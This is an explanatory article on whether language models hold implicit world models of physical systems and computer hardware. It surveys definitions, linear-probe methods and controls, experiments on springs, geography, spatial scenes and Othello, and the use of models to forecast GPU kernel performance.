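# Do language models contain working models of physical systems and computer hardware? Definitions, tests and evidence

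## What does it mean for a language model to contain a model of a physical system?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing to assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of each successive token in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage, so the same task covers texts of any length. The training objective doesn't refer to springs, planets or computer chips, but the training text describes them. One explanation for why the network predicts text well is that it builds an internal stand-in for whatever system the text describes, which researchers call an implicit world model.

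If a language model contains a model of a physical system, the model of the system has to show up in the network's activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular text. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, often thousands long. A stack of layers then revises each list using information from earlier tokens, and the final list for the last token determines the prediction. Training sets the weights, which determine how one layer's activations lead to the next and then stay the same for every text. So facts about the pendulum in one particular story must be in the activations, while a law that holds for all pendulums could be stored in the weights.

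A language model might come to model a physical system because doing so helps it predict text. *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024), a lecture at a summer course, gives the example of written instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers. Sensible instructions never include emptying a beaker that is already empty, so a network that keeps track of the contents can rule out continuations that look fine as English. Andreas conceded that a network would get much of the same benefit, without representing any liquid, by tracking only which beakers have been the object of the verb "empty".

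### State and dynamics

The state of a system is the set of facts about it at one moment that are enough to determine what it can do next. Its dynamics are the rule for how one state leads to the next.

Take a mass on a spring, without friction. Its acceleration always points back towards the resting point and grows in proportion to the distance from it: acceleration = −ω²x, where x is the position and ω is a constant that depends on the stiffness of the spring and the size of the mass. Let ω be 1 radian per second, and release the mass from rest one centimetre to the right. Position readings every π/3 seconds (a little over a second) run 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, and then 1 again. The reading 0.5 turns up twice per cycle. On one occasion −0.5 comes next, on the other 1. Position alone is therefore not the state. Velocity, v, settles which way the mass is going, and the pair (x, v) is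 enough to determine everything that follows. For a time step Δt, and writing θ for ωΔt, the exact rule is:

- next x = x cos θ + (v/ω) sin θ
- next v = v cos θ − ωx sin θ

An observer rarely sees the whole state. A photograph of the spring, for example, shows the position of the mass but not its velocity. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, therefore describe a simulator as something that holds a state, updates it by a rule and renders it into observations. Many definitions also include actions. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) writes the dynamics as a function that takes the current state and an action, such as a push on the mass, and returns the next state.

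### Explicit and implicit world models

"World model" has an older use in robotics and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. In these fields, engineers train a dedicated component to predict what happens next from the present state and a proposed action. A robot can then test a movement in the component before making it. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, calls this an explicit world model and says the literature uses "world model" inconsistently. In what Oh calls an implicit world model, the predictive knowledge is in the network's representations and there is no separate dynamics function to call, so researchers have to search for that knowledge.

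Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that next-token prediction might produce a world model because text is full of events, actions and their consequences. The boundary between such a model and an explicit world model can blur. If an agent's log is written as text, with observations and actions alternating, predicting it token by token includes predicting the observation that follows each action, which is what an explicit world model does. Zhu also cautions that a plausible sequence may be inaccurate, especially after unfamiliar actions or over long chains of steps.

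Researchers also disagree about how much a representation has to do to count as a world model. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) reserves the term for systems whose internal state represents the consequences of actions on the world. By that definition, a network that represented the position of every planet but not how planets move would not have a world model.

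### A definition that experiments can check

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a less demanding but precise definition, which has four steps.

1. There is a world, W, and an observation function, α, that turns the world into the network's input.
2. The network turns that input into an output. Cut it at some layer, so that an early part, f₁, computes activations from the input, and a late part, f₂, computes the output from the activations.
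3. Choose a simplified state, M, and a function φ that gives the simplified state for any condition w of the world.
4. The activations contain a world model if some simple function g recovers the simplified state from them: g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a robot vacuum cleaner and a real 2017 network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews.

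| Part | Robot vacuum cleaner | Review predictor |
|---|---|---|
| World | A living room with the robot in it | The reviewers and their feelings |
| Input | Camera image | Text of the review so far |
| Output | Commands to the motors | Next character |
| Simplified state M | Robot's place on a floor plan | Writer's sentiment |
| Simple function g | For example, a weighted sum of activations | The value of a single neuron |

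For the vacuum cleaner, the equation in step 4 compares two ways of getting from the living room to a point on the floor plan. In one, a person finds the point with a tape measure. In the other, the camera's input passes through the early layers and then g. The two results must agree, at least approximately. Li and colleagues take a partial match as evidence that a world model explains part of the network's behaviour and assorted rules of thumb explain the rest.

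The function g must be simple because otherwise it could compute the robot's position itself, and any network that preserved the information in the image would count as containing a model. Researchers therefore usually require g to be linear, meaning a weighted sum of the activations. They call such a function, when fitted to data, a linear probe, and they call the quantity it recovers decodable. The function φ must also be restricted, because otherwise one could pick any g and define M as its output. Where the world is too messy to describe mathematically, Li and colleagues accept a φ that people can understand and human labellers can compute.

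Even so, the bare definition admits trivial cases. Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude them.

**Learned.** An equally simple function of the raw input must not be able to recover M. A result can easily fail this test. Suppose a network reads successive positions of a spring whose ω never varies. The velocity is then ω(x cos θ − previous x)/sin θ, a weighted sum of the last two readings, so a linear probe would find velocity in almost any network that retains its input, trained or not. Li and colleagues make the general point using a theorem by Floris Takens, under which 2n + 1 successive readings of one quantity are usually enough to reconstruct the full state of an n-dimensional system. The same problem arises in language, where simple counts of which words occur near each other already encode rough geography linearly.

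If the constant ω varies from one example to the next, however, no weighted sum of the readings can equal it, because doubling the size of the swing doubles every such sum but leaves ω unchanged. So if a linear probe recovers ω from the activations, the network has computed it.

**Emergent.** No simple function of the output may recover M either. It is unsurprising to find sentiment represented inside a network whose task is to report a reviewer's sentiment, or position and velocity inside one whose task is to print both. Li and colleagues do not use "emergent" in the sense it often has elsewhere, of an ability that appears suddenly during training.

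M must be **causal**, meaning that the output depends on it. A network could hold a perfect floor plan in activations that no later layer reads, and the floor plan would then have no effect on the output. In the strongest case, M alone determines the output, and the world model is "causally complete". A weaker, more realistic requirement is that M determines some aspect of the output. Radford and colleagues tested this in the review predictor by fixing the value of its sentiment neuron. The predictor wrote negative text when the neuron was held at zero and positive text when it was held at one. The neuron does not determine the next character, so this world model is causal but incomplete.

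Information that probes can decode from a network's activations does not always have the expected causal effect on its output. Brodjian and colleagues found this in networks trained on a flat world of two moving discs. Probes recovered the discs' positions well, but pushing the activations along the probes' directions did not move the discs properly in the predicted frame.

Li and colleagues also allow a world model to be *local*, meaning it operates only for some inputs, such as stories about beakers. They suspect that researchers won't find anything broader in a general-purpose system.

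Li and colleagues' definition does not depend on accuracy. A program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a table, but they see no use in saying that the table models the game. More important for physics, their definition covers only the representation of a state. They leave for future work the question of whether a network also simulates how the state changes.

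### Maps and simulators

Andreas's lecture provides terms for what the definition leaves out, drawn from models of the solar system. A printed map shows a fixed arrangement, including how much farther Saturn is from the sun than Mercury, but not where the planets will be in three weeks. An orrery, a clockwork model turned by a crank, can show their future positions and the date of the next eclipse. But its gears have the actual orbits built into them, so it cannot show what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places. That requires a simulator that computes the gravitational pull of every body on every other. Each successive model can be used to answer more questions but takes more work to build and set up.

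Andreas treats being a model as a matter of degree on this scale, and in 2024 he placed language models between maps and orreries. He thought they might rank higher when they had tools or could write out intermediate work. A model that writes out its work keeps part of the state in its text, where anyone can read it. Li and colleagues say their definition makes the map end of the scale precise.

A map also needs a user. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, which describes the scale from an essay by Andreas, raises the question of what uses the map when it is inside a brain or a machine. In a neural network, only the later layers could use it, and the causal condition tests whether they do.

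With the spring, the scale comes down to three things that a network might or might not do.

A language model might store the system's position, and perhaps its velocity, in its activations, where a probe could read them as 0.5 and −0.87. Together these values give the system's complete state, but only at one moment.

A language model might store the law that governs the system. For a given spring and time step, the update rule has four coefficients: cos θ (twice), (sin θ)/ω and −ω sin θ. A network could hold these in its activations if they differ from text to text, or in its weights if they never change. A physics textbook also stores the law, but someone has to apply it to make a prediction.

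The language model might also run the law. It would combine the coefficients with the state (0.5, −0.87) to get (−0.5, −0.87), then feed that result back in to get (−1, 0). A chain of predictions in which each predicted state is the next input is called a rollout.

A correct answer does not show which of these took place. The position after k steps is also x₀ cos kθ + (v₀/ω) sin kθ, where x₀ and v₀ are the starting values, so a network could calculate step 100 directly, without calculating the 99 steps before it. It could also have memorised the series. Telling these methods apart requires examining the network's internal computations. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) did this with small networks trained only on numerical series from springs. It compared three ways of computing the next step, and the evidence favoured the exact four-coefficient rule,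 known as the matrix exponential method. The evidence was much weaker for systems with friction, and the study could not rule out that the networks were also using other methods.

### What a program computes and what the chip does

A computer running a program changes in two respects at once, and a network could model either without the other.

When a computer runs a program, a model can track the values that the program computes or the dynamics of the hardware. For the values, the state consists of the contents of the variables and the place that execution has reached, and the rules of the programming language are the dynamics. Those rules give the same result on any chip that works correctly. Hardware dynamics are how the chip behaves while it runs the code, including how long it takes, how data moves and what is in the cache, a small fast memory close to the processor. Engineers make the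 same distinction between functional simulators, which reproduce what a chip computes, and timing simulators, which also reproduce how long it takes.

Much of the research on hardware concerns graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many similar operations at the same time. NVIDIA's *Intro to CUDA C++* defines a GPU kernel as a function that runs on the GPU in many parallel threads. The standard first example, used in NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Programming Guide*, is a kernel that adds two lists of numbers, where each thread can add one pair.

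Suppose a kernel adds two lists of 100 million four-byte numbers, element by element. Each addition reads eight bytes and writes four, so the kernel moves 1.2 gigabytes. If the chip's memory can move one terabyte per second, the job takes at least 1.2 milliseconds, however fast the arithmetic is. Doubling the memory speed halves that minimum but doesn't change the sums. Knowing how to add is enough to work out the sums, but working out the minimum time also requires knowing how much data the kernel moves and how fast the memory can move it.

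Tests of AI-written kernels measure correctness and speed separately. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, 2026) used a benchmark that checks a kernel's results against a reference program, then times the kernel if the results are right. After training on 80 such tasks, a language model with 120 billion parameters wrote kernels that were correct 98.4% of the time. Their average speedup was 0.87, so they tended to run slower than the code they were supposed to beat.

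Under Li and colleagues' definition, an implicit world model of hardware would have the running chip as its world, the kernel's text as its input, and something like the cache's contents as its simplified state. Barnes describes "internal simulations of how code interacts with hardware" as a research direction, not something the work demonstrated. More modestly, a language model can serve as a surrogate, a model whose prediction replaces a resource-intensive measurement. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) gives a language model two kernels and a table of the chip's specifications, and has it either predict how much faster one kernel will run than the other or defer to a measurement on a real GPU. Good predictions might come from something like a simulation, or equally from repeated statements in the training data that a certain optimization tends to help.

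Four kinds of evidence bear on these questions, for both physical systems and computer hardware. Researchers can train a probe to recover a quantity, such as velocity, from a network's activations. They can also intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as it should for a new value of that quantity. They can test the network's behaviour by checking its answers against the system's known rules. Finally, they can use the network as a simulator and compare its rollouts with what the real system does.

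## Can physical quantities be read from a model's internal activity?

To fit a linear probe to a language model, researchers need a set of texts and, for each text, the model's activations and the true value of some quantity.

### Fitting and checking a linear probe

Suppose there are n texts and the chosen layer has d activations at the chosen token. The activations form a table, A, with n rows and d columns, and the true values form a column, Y. The probe is a column of d weights, W, and its predictions are AW. The usual method, ridge regression, finds the weights that minimise

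‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the total squared error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The weights that minimise the sum have an exact formula, W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY, where I is the identity matrix.

The standard score is R², which equals 1 minus the ratio of the probe's total squared error to the total squared error from always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe no better than guessing the average scores 0. Researchers compute R² on held-out texts, which they did not use to fit the probe, because a layer can have thousands of activations, and a probe with more weights than examples can usually fit any list of numbers exactly unless large weights are penalized. On new texts, such a probe can do worse than guessing the average, which makes R² negative.

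Two controls check how much of a score comes from the probe itself. In one, researchers shuffle the labels, so that each text gets another text's true value, and refit the probe. In the other, they replace the quantity with random numbers of a similar size. The held-out score should drop to about zero in both cases. The random numbers need to have the same structure as the real quantity. If the quantity stays constant through a whole series of readings, the random number should too, because a probe might succeed just by identifying which series a reading comes from.

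Running the probe on something other than a trained network also helps. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello that seemed to represent the board. Probes fitted to random mixtures of the moves also showed some of the board's layout, but in a weaker and more jumbled form.

As with the robot's position, a complex probe could compute a physical quantity itself. Suppose the activations contain only the position x and velocity v of a mass on a spring. When the mass is at rest, it has the same energy at x = 1 and x = −1, and less at x = 0. A linear probe would fail to find energy because it computes a weighted sum of x and v, and any such sum that is equal in the first two cases has the same value in the third. A small neural network used as a probe could square x and v and add the squares,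 so it would find energy even in a model that had never computed it.

Even when a linear probe passes every control, the model may not use the quantity that the probe decodes. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) decoded energy with an R² near 1 from networks whose next-state predictions did not depend on it.

### Places and dates

The best-known early result concerned geography and history. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave the Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from those activations. They did the same for landmarks within the United States and New York City, and also fitted probes for three kinds of dates, including the death years of 37,539 historical figures.

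For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, R² on held-out names was 0.91 for places worldwide and 0.84 for years of death, but only 0.36 for locations within New York City. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did about as well as linear ones. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, recovered some of this information with a simpler method that doesn't require fitting a probe. They averaged the differences between a few early and late texts to get a "time" direction, then ordered other texts along it.

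Gurnee and Tegmark noted that their probes could succeed even if the model stored only which country each place is in, because a probe could learn each country's latitude. To test this, they left out one country at a time when fitting the probes. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guesses would score 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They called this weak evidence that the model represents geography and that the probe memorises how to convert it into degrees. They claimed to have found only "basic ingredients" of a model of how things change.

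Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, raised the more basic objection that much of this information is available from word statistics without running a language model. A static word embedding is a fixed list of numbers for each word, computed from the words that tend to appear near it, so "sharp" has the same list in "sharp pain" and "sharp suit". Barenholtz averaged the embeddings of the words in each name and fitted the same kind of probe to these averages for the same places and people.

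These averages reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death. Part of the remaining gap came from ambiguous names, since people with the same name get the same average. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static embedding for each Wikipedia article. The table compares the methods on the names that have an article embedding.

| Source of the numbers | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, km | R², year of death | Median error, years |
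|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B (language model) | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B (language model) | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

A high R² is easier to get here than it looks. Guessing the average location of the correct country gives an R² of 0.96 or more, and guessing the correct century gives almost exactly 1. Word statistics can plausibly supply both the country and the century, because places in a country share a language and institutions. Some of the clues are odd. For example, the embeddings of eastern place names are close to those of British spellings such as "organising".

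The language models still do better than static embeddings in some ways. Llama-2-7B's typical error on places is less than a third of the article embeddings' error, and Pythia's is half, even though its R² is about the same as theirs. Llama-2 also orders places within a country better than GloVe does, though still not well, with a correlation with true latitude of 0.35 against GloVe's 0.06. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every method did worse than guessing the average. When he left out whole historical periods, the two language models kept a little accuracy (R² of 0.11 and 0.19) and the static embeddings had none.

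Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack world models. The article embeddings have an unfair advantage because someone has already identified the person or place, and the largest language model in the comparison has only 7 billion parameters. But the objection also applies outside geography, since stories could also be classified from static embeddings by which of 12 emotions a character felt. Accuracy was 41–51%, compared with 8% for uniform guessing, even though the stories were written to avoid naming the emotion.

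The objection is stronger for some physical quantities than for others, because averaging discards order. Reversing the order of the readings from a spring leaves their average unchanged but flips the sign of the velocity, so no average of the words could show which way the mass is moving. Energy is the same in both directions, so this argument doesn't rule out reading it from an average.

### Objects in a described scene

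A model has to get the position of a cup in a story from the text, unlike the location of Paris. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) studied such scenes using a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The prompts placed 61 kinds of objects in six spatial relations, as in "The cup is above the table."

Linear probes recovered the relation almost perfectly. Tehenan and colleagues then tested whether the directions for the six relations were arranged like directions in real space, with "below" opposite "above". In the full set of activations at layer 24, this held well only for left and right, which were within 15° of exact opposites. Above and below were 63° off, and in front and behind were 84° off, which is close to unrelated. When the researchers kept only the three dimensions in which the data varied most, all three pairs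 were within about 12° of exact opposites. Keeping only these dimensions also reduced the angle between the sum of the "above" and "right" directions and the direction for "diagonally above and right" from 67° to 7°. The neat three-dimensional arrangement is therefore only part of how the model represents these relations.

They also added a relation's direction to the activations and asked the model where the object was. The model named the new relation in 74% of cases overall. It did so every time for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5% of the time for "behind".

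The prompts contain the answer, so a program that searched the sentence for the word "above" would recover the relation too. The result therefore fails the "learned" condition in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition. The steering result has a similar weakness, since pushing the model towards the word "above" would also make it answer "above". A harder test would describe several objects and probe for a relation that no sentence states. The scenes are also static, as Tehenan and colleagues acknowledge. In a behavioural test with mazes, *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* found that models treated each question about a maze separately and did not build up knowledge of its layout.

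### Three masses on springs

Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) studied a moving physical system in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*. Earlier work, including studies of orbits, had mostly used small networks trained for the purpose. Song and colleagues used Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model with 14 billion parameters, without extra training.

The researchers simulated three masses joined in a row by two springs and free to slide along a line. Each run had its own masses, springs and starting conditions. The prompt identified the system and listed the three positions, without velocities, at 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 evenly spaced time steps. The model had to forecast the next 32 steps. At each new step, they supplied the true positions of the first two masses, x₁ and x₂, and the model predicted only the third, x₃.

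The researchers measured two errors: one in position, and one in the change of position from each step to the next, which stands in for velocity. They divided each by the standard deviation of the true values and combined them as

r = √(position error² + velocity error²)

A flat forecast at the average position scores 1 on the first error and about 1 on the second, so r is about 1.4. If only position were measured, this forecast could look moderately good even though it misses the oscillation entirely. Both errors fell as the history got longer.

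Song and colleagues recorded activations in 11 of the model's 40 layers, at the separator just before it wrote x₃. They calculated the correlation between each of a layer's 5,120 activations and a physical quantity, without fitting a probe, and looked at the 30 strongest correlations, whether positive or negative.

Total energy correlated with activations in every layer, much more strongly than random numbers of the same size did. Kinetic energy (energy of motion), potential energy (energy stored in the springs) and the Lagrangian (kinetic minus potential energy) showed a clearer pattern. Their correlations were weak in the early layers, peaked around the middle, and then stayed level or fell slightly. They also grew with the length of the history. In Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the peak correlation with the Lagrangian rose with model size. In the Gemma 3 and Ministral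 3 families, the correlations varied differently across layers.

As a control, the researchers ran 500 simulations to collect 20 in which the forecast failed badly, and compared these with 20 successes. Correlations with kinetic energy, potential energy and the Lagrangian were higher in the successes, though the difference was less pronounced for total energy. Correlations with position and velocity were higher in the failures, which is surprising if the model works by tracking the system's state, because position and velocity make up that state. However, this method could miss a velocity signal spread thinly over many activations, which a linear probe might find. The failed forecasts were also all nearly flat lines, and Song and colleagues caution that the contrast may reflect that.

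Finally, Song and colleagues tested whether the activations that correlate with energy affect the forecast. For every activation, they calculated how much a small proportional change would alter the probability of the digits in x₃. They grouped the activations by their correlation with a quantity and fitted a line relating each group's average correlation to its typical influence on the digits. In successful forecasts, the slope was positive in the middle layers for the energy-related quantities. It was generally near zero in failed forecasts, and for position and velocity. They concluded that the energy-related activations contribute to the forecast and don't just copy the input.

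### Energy or the size of the swing?

A simpler explanation to rule out is that the model's internal activity reflects only the variance of the positions, a standard measure of how spread out a list of numbers is. The energy of a single mass on a spring is E = ½kA², where k is the spring's stiffness and A is the greatest distance from the resting point. Over whole cycles, the average squared distance from the resting point is A²/2. This is also the variance of the positions, so the energy equals k times the variance. The spring in the previous section gave readings of 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5, whose variance is 0.5. Doubling the swing makes both the variance and the energy four times as large.

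An activation that tracked how widely the past numbers vary would therefore correlate with energy, but it would track variation in share prices in the same way. A longer history would also make its estimate more accurate and strengthen its correlation with energy, as Song and colleagues' correlations strengthened.

The controls mostly do not rule out the possibility that the activations encode spread rather than energy. Comparing energy with random numbers shows that the activations reflect some property of each run, but that property could be the spread. The comparisons with position and velocity rule out copying of the latest values but not a summary of all the past ones. The influence calculation doesn't help either, because the spread is useful for forecasting. Failed forecasts might be those in which the model did not track the spread accurately.

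The random-number comparison may also be too easy to pass. Energy is constant during a run, so 20 runs supply only 20 different values. If 5,120 activations each took an arbitrary value for each run and kept it throughout, the best of them would have a correlation of about 0.75 with energy by chance, and the thirtieth best about 0.6. If the random numbers changed at every time step, giving 640 different values, these correlations would be about 0.15 and 0.11. Song and colleagues specify only that the random numbers had the same scale as the energy. A fair control would keep each random number fixed for a whole run.

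Varying the masses and springs could in principle separate energy from spread, since two runs with equal spread can have different energies. But then the positions do not determine the energy, because doubling every mass and every spring's stiffness doubles the energy without changing the motion. A model could at most use the positions to work out the energy relative to, say, one of the masses.

It is also unclear how much of the spread remained in the prompts. The researchers describe rescaling each series using its own minimum and range. With their stated settings, every series would run from about 0.23 to about 1, removing most differences in amplitude and much of the information about energy. But x₃ stays between 0.976 and 1.000 in their example prompt.

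The Lagrangian is better evidence than total energy. For a single spring, it swings between −E and +E twice per cycle and averages zero, so an activation that tracked only the overall spread would not follow it. However, the Lagrangian falls as the squared distance from the resting point rises, so the activation could be tracking that distance instead. Song and colleagues checked x₃², but they define x₃ as a position on the line, not as a distance from the resting point. Far from zero, a position and its square vary in almost the same pattern, so this may not be a good test of squared distance.

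There is also a shortcut through the forecasting task. No outside force acts on the three masses, so their centre of mass moves at a constant speed. It follows that

x₃ = a + bt − (m₁/m₃)x₁ − (m₂/m₃)x₂

where t is time, m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the masses, and a and b are constants for the run. The model sees the true x₁ and x₂ at each step before it writes x₃. It could forecast well by estimating four numbers from the history, without representing springs, velocities or energy, and the readings in the example prompt follow such a sum closely. Asking the model to forecast all three positions would remove the shortcut.

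Two simple changes to the experiment would help distinguish energy from spread. Researchers could shuffle the readings, which keeps their spread but destroys the motion. This should change an activation that tracks energy but not one that tracks spread. They could also compare oscillators with the same mass and amplitude but different frequencies, which have equal spread but more energy at higher frequencies. So far, Song and colleagues have shown that a language model's activations contain information related to energy, but not that the model computes energy.

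### Models keep the parts of a state that the task needs

A probe can also fail to find a quantity because the model doesn't need it. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) tested this with a text-based planning task. An agent stands at one container in a row, and the prompt describes what each container holds now and should hold at the end. The model has to write a list of moves, such as going left or picking up a letter.

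A complete description of the situation contains more than the task needs. Predicting the effect of any move requires knowing what is in every container. Judging how good each move is requires only the agent's location, what is within reach, and the next places to visit. Choosing the best move requires even less, just the next object to handle and its direction. Li, Cao and Cheung took these three levels of detail from reinforcement learning, where researchers call a simplified state an abstraction. They trained probes to find each level's facts in the activations the model uses to predict its next words.

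The table gives results for Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters, before and after training on the task. Training raised its success rate from 2% to 92%. A score of 0 is no better than guessing from how common each answer is, and 100 is perfect.

| Fact | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's location | 59 | 99 |
| Objects within reach | 54 | 95 |
| Direction of the next object | 46 | 92 |
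| Next object to handle | 32 | 83 |
| What the agent is holding | 31 | 30 |
| What each container holds | 8 | 9 |
| Names of the containers | 18 | 18 |

After training, the probes mostly got better at recovering facts that help to choose a move. The contents of all the containers, which a simulator would need, stayed almost impossible to recover. One exception was what the agent was holding, which the probes still recovered poorly even though it matters to the task. In another version of the task, where the agent sometimes had to paint objects, the score for one colour-related fact rose from 0 to 38, but the scores for the colours themselves stayed close to 0.

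The missing facts were still present elsewhere in the network. When the researchers probed a trained Llama-2 model at the tokens where the prompt mentions an object, they could recover which container the object was in with a score of about 96. Later layers can use information from those tokens, so the model does not need to copy everything to the position where it predicts the next word. A negative result from a probe therefore applies only to the token and layer the researchers chose. These probes were small two-layer neural networks. Linear probes scored lower on the next places to visit, so some of the facts were present only in a form that takes further computation to extract.

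Li, Cao and Cheung used their framework to reinterpret the Othello result. The legal moves in a position reveal most of the board, so a network that has learned only to pick legal moves will also encode most of the board. A probe would give the same result for this network as for one that had learned to model the game itself. The same problem arises in a physical forecasting task whenever predicting the next number requires nearly the whole state.

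It is less clear whether different training data would make a model keep more information about the state. Li, Cao and Cheung added random legal moves to the plans they trained on, but this did not improve recovery of the facts needed to predict the effects of moves. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) found that models trained on valid sequences of actions did linearly encode which actions were possible and some, but not all, of the facts about the state. Training sequences that covered more of the possible states, such as random walks, generally improved this encoding. The random moves that Li, Cao and Cheung added to goal-directed plans may have visited too few states to have the same effect.

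## Does the model use the quantities that can be read from it?

Researchers use interventions to test whether a model uses a quantity that a probe can decode. They overwrite part of the activations while the model processes an input, let the remaining layers run as usual, and observe the output. If the output changes as expected for the quantity's new value, the model uses the quantity. Song and colleagues' influence calculation was not such a test, because it did not swap in the energy from a different run and check whether the forecast changed to match.

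### Editing the board inside an Othello network

The best-known interventions concern the board game Othello. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The list of squares played so far determines the position, but working it out requires keeping track of every colour change.

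Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained an eight-layer network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the list of squares played, without the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorised games could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they retrained the network without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

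They then fitted probes to recover what was on each square. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% they got wrong on an untrained network. Small neural network probes got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a nonlinear probe might itself compute the board. An untrained network's activations also preserve some record of the moves, yet the same probes got about 26% of squares wrong on that network, which counts against this explanation.

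The intervention was a stronger test. The researchers chose a position and one square, say a white disc on E6, and adjusted the activations x until the probe reported a black disc there. Each adjustment had the form

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

where L is the probe's error measured against the altered board, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Changing a single layer is unlikely to work, because later layers also read activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the original board. The researchers therefore repeated the change at several layers in a row.

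Turning over one disc changes which moves are legal. If the altered board allowed N legal moves, the researchers took the network's N most probable moves and counted as errors any illegal moves in that set and any legal moves missing from it. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors with the intervention and 2.68 without it. They also tried 1,000 altered boards that no legal game can reach, so the network could not have seen them in training. On these, the intervention reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

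*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why linear probes had failed. The network represents a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not as black or white. The direction that represents black on one turn therefore represents white on the next, so no single weighted sum can recover colour on both. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate. Editing also became simpler, because adding a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activations was enough to turn over an opponent's disc. The average number of errors was 0.10 with this intervention and 2.72 without it.

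Researchers have since found similar board representations in networks trained on chess. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports them in other kinds of network trained on Othello.

### Partial rules instead of one algorithm

The Othello network uses a representation of the board, but it does not compute the board by updating it after every move, as a person would. A game can last 60 moves, and applying 60 updates one after another would take about 60 layers, but the network has only eight. Nanda and colleagues did find that the activations encode which discs the latest move flips, and that altering this information changes the predicted moves.

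The network makes some predictions before the full board can be read from it. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the probes recovered all 64 squares correctly with the first layer at which the network's most probable moves matched the legal ones. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes matched at an earlier layer, and this became more common towards the end. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a rough rule may be good enough. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still changed the predictions in late positions, with only 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to combine at least two methods.

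Later work examined individual neurons, the units within a layer. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one neuron that earlier researchers had found. It responds when the latest move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule covers one small part of the board, and it can be wrong because the neuron responds regardless of whose discs are on B4 and C4.

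To see how common such rules are, Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each neuron. A decision tree predicts a number from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, here about the board and the latest move. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons they examined in layer 5, a tree with at most four questions per prediction predicted the neuron's activity with an R² above 0.7. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced these neurons with the fitted trees, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

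They also tested whether each rule had a specific effect. For each playable square, they switched off the neurons that respond to one pattern making a move there legal, such as a particular diagonal. The move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, and in 8% of positions where a different pattern did. These figures exclude squares near the centre, where the method worked less well. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe. But even with the targeted pattern, the move usually kept at least a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must support it too.

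Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the Othello network as an example of a partial world model, because it uses brittle rules of thumb alongside its internal representation of the board.

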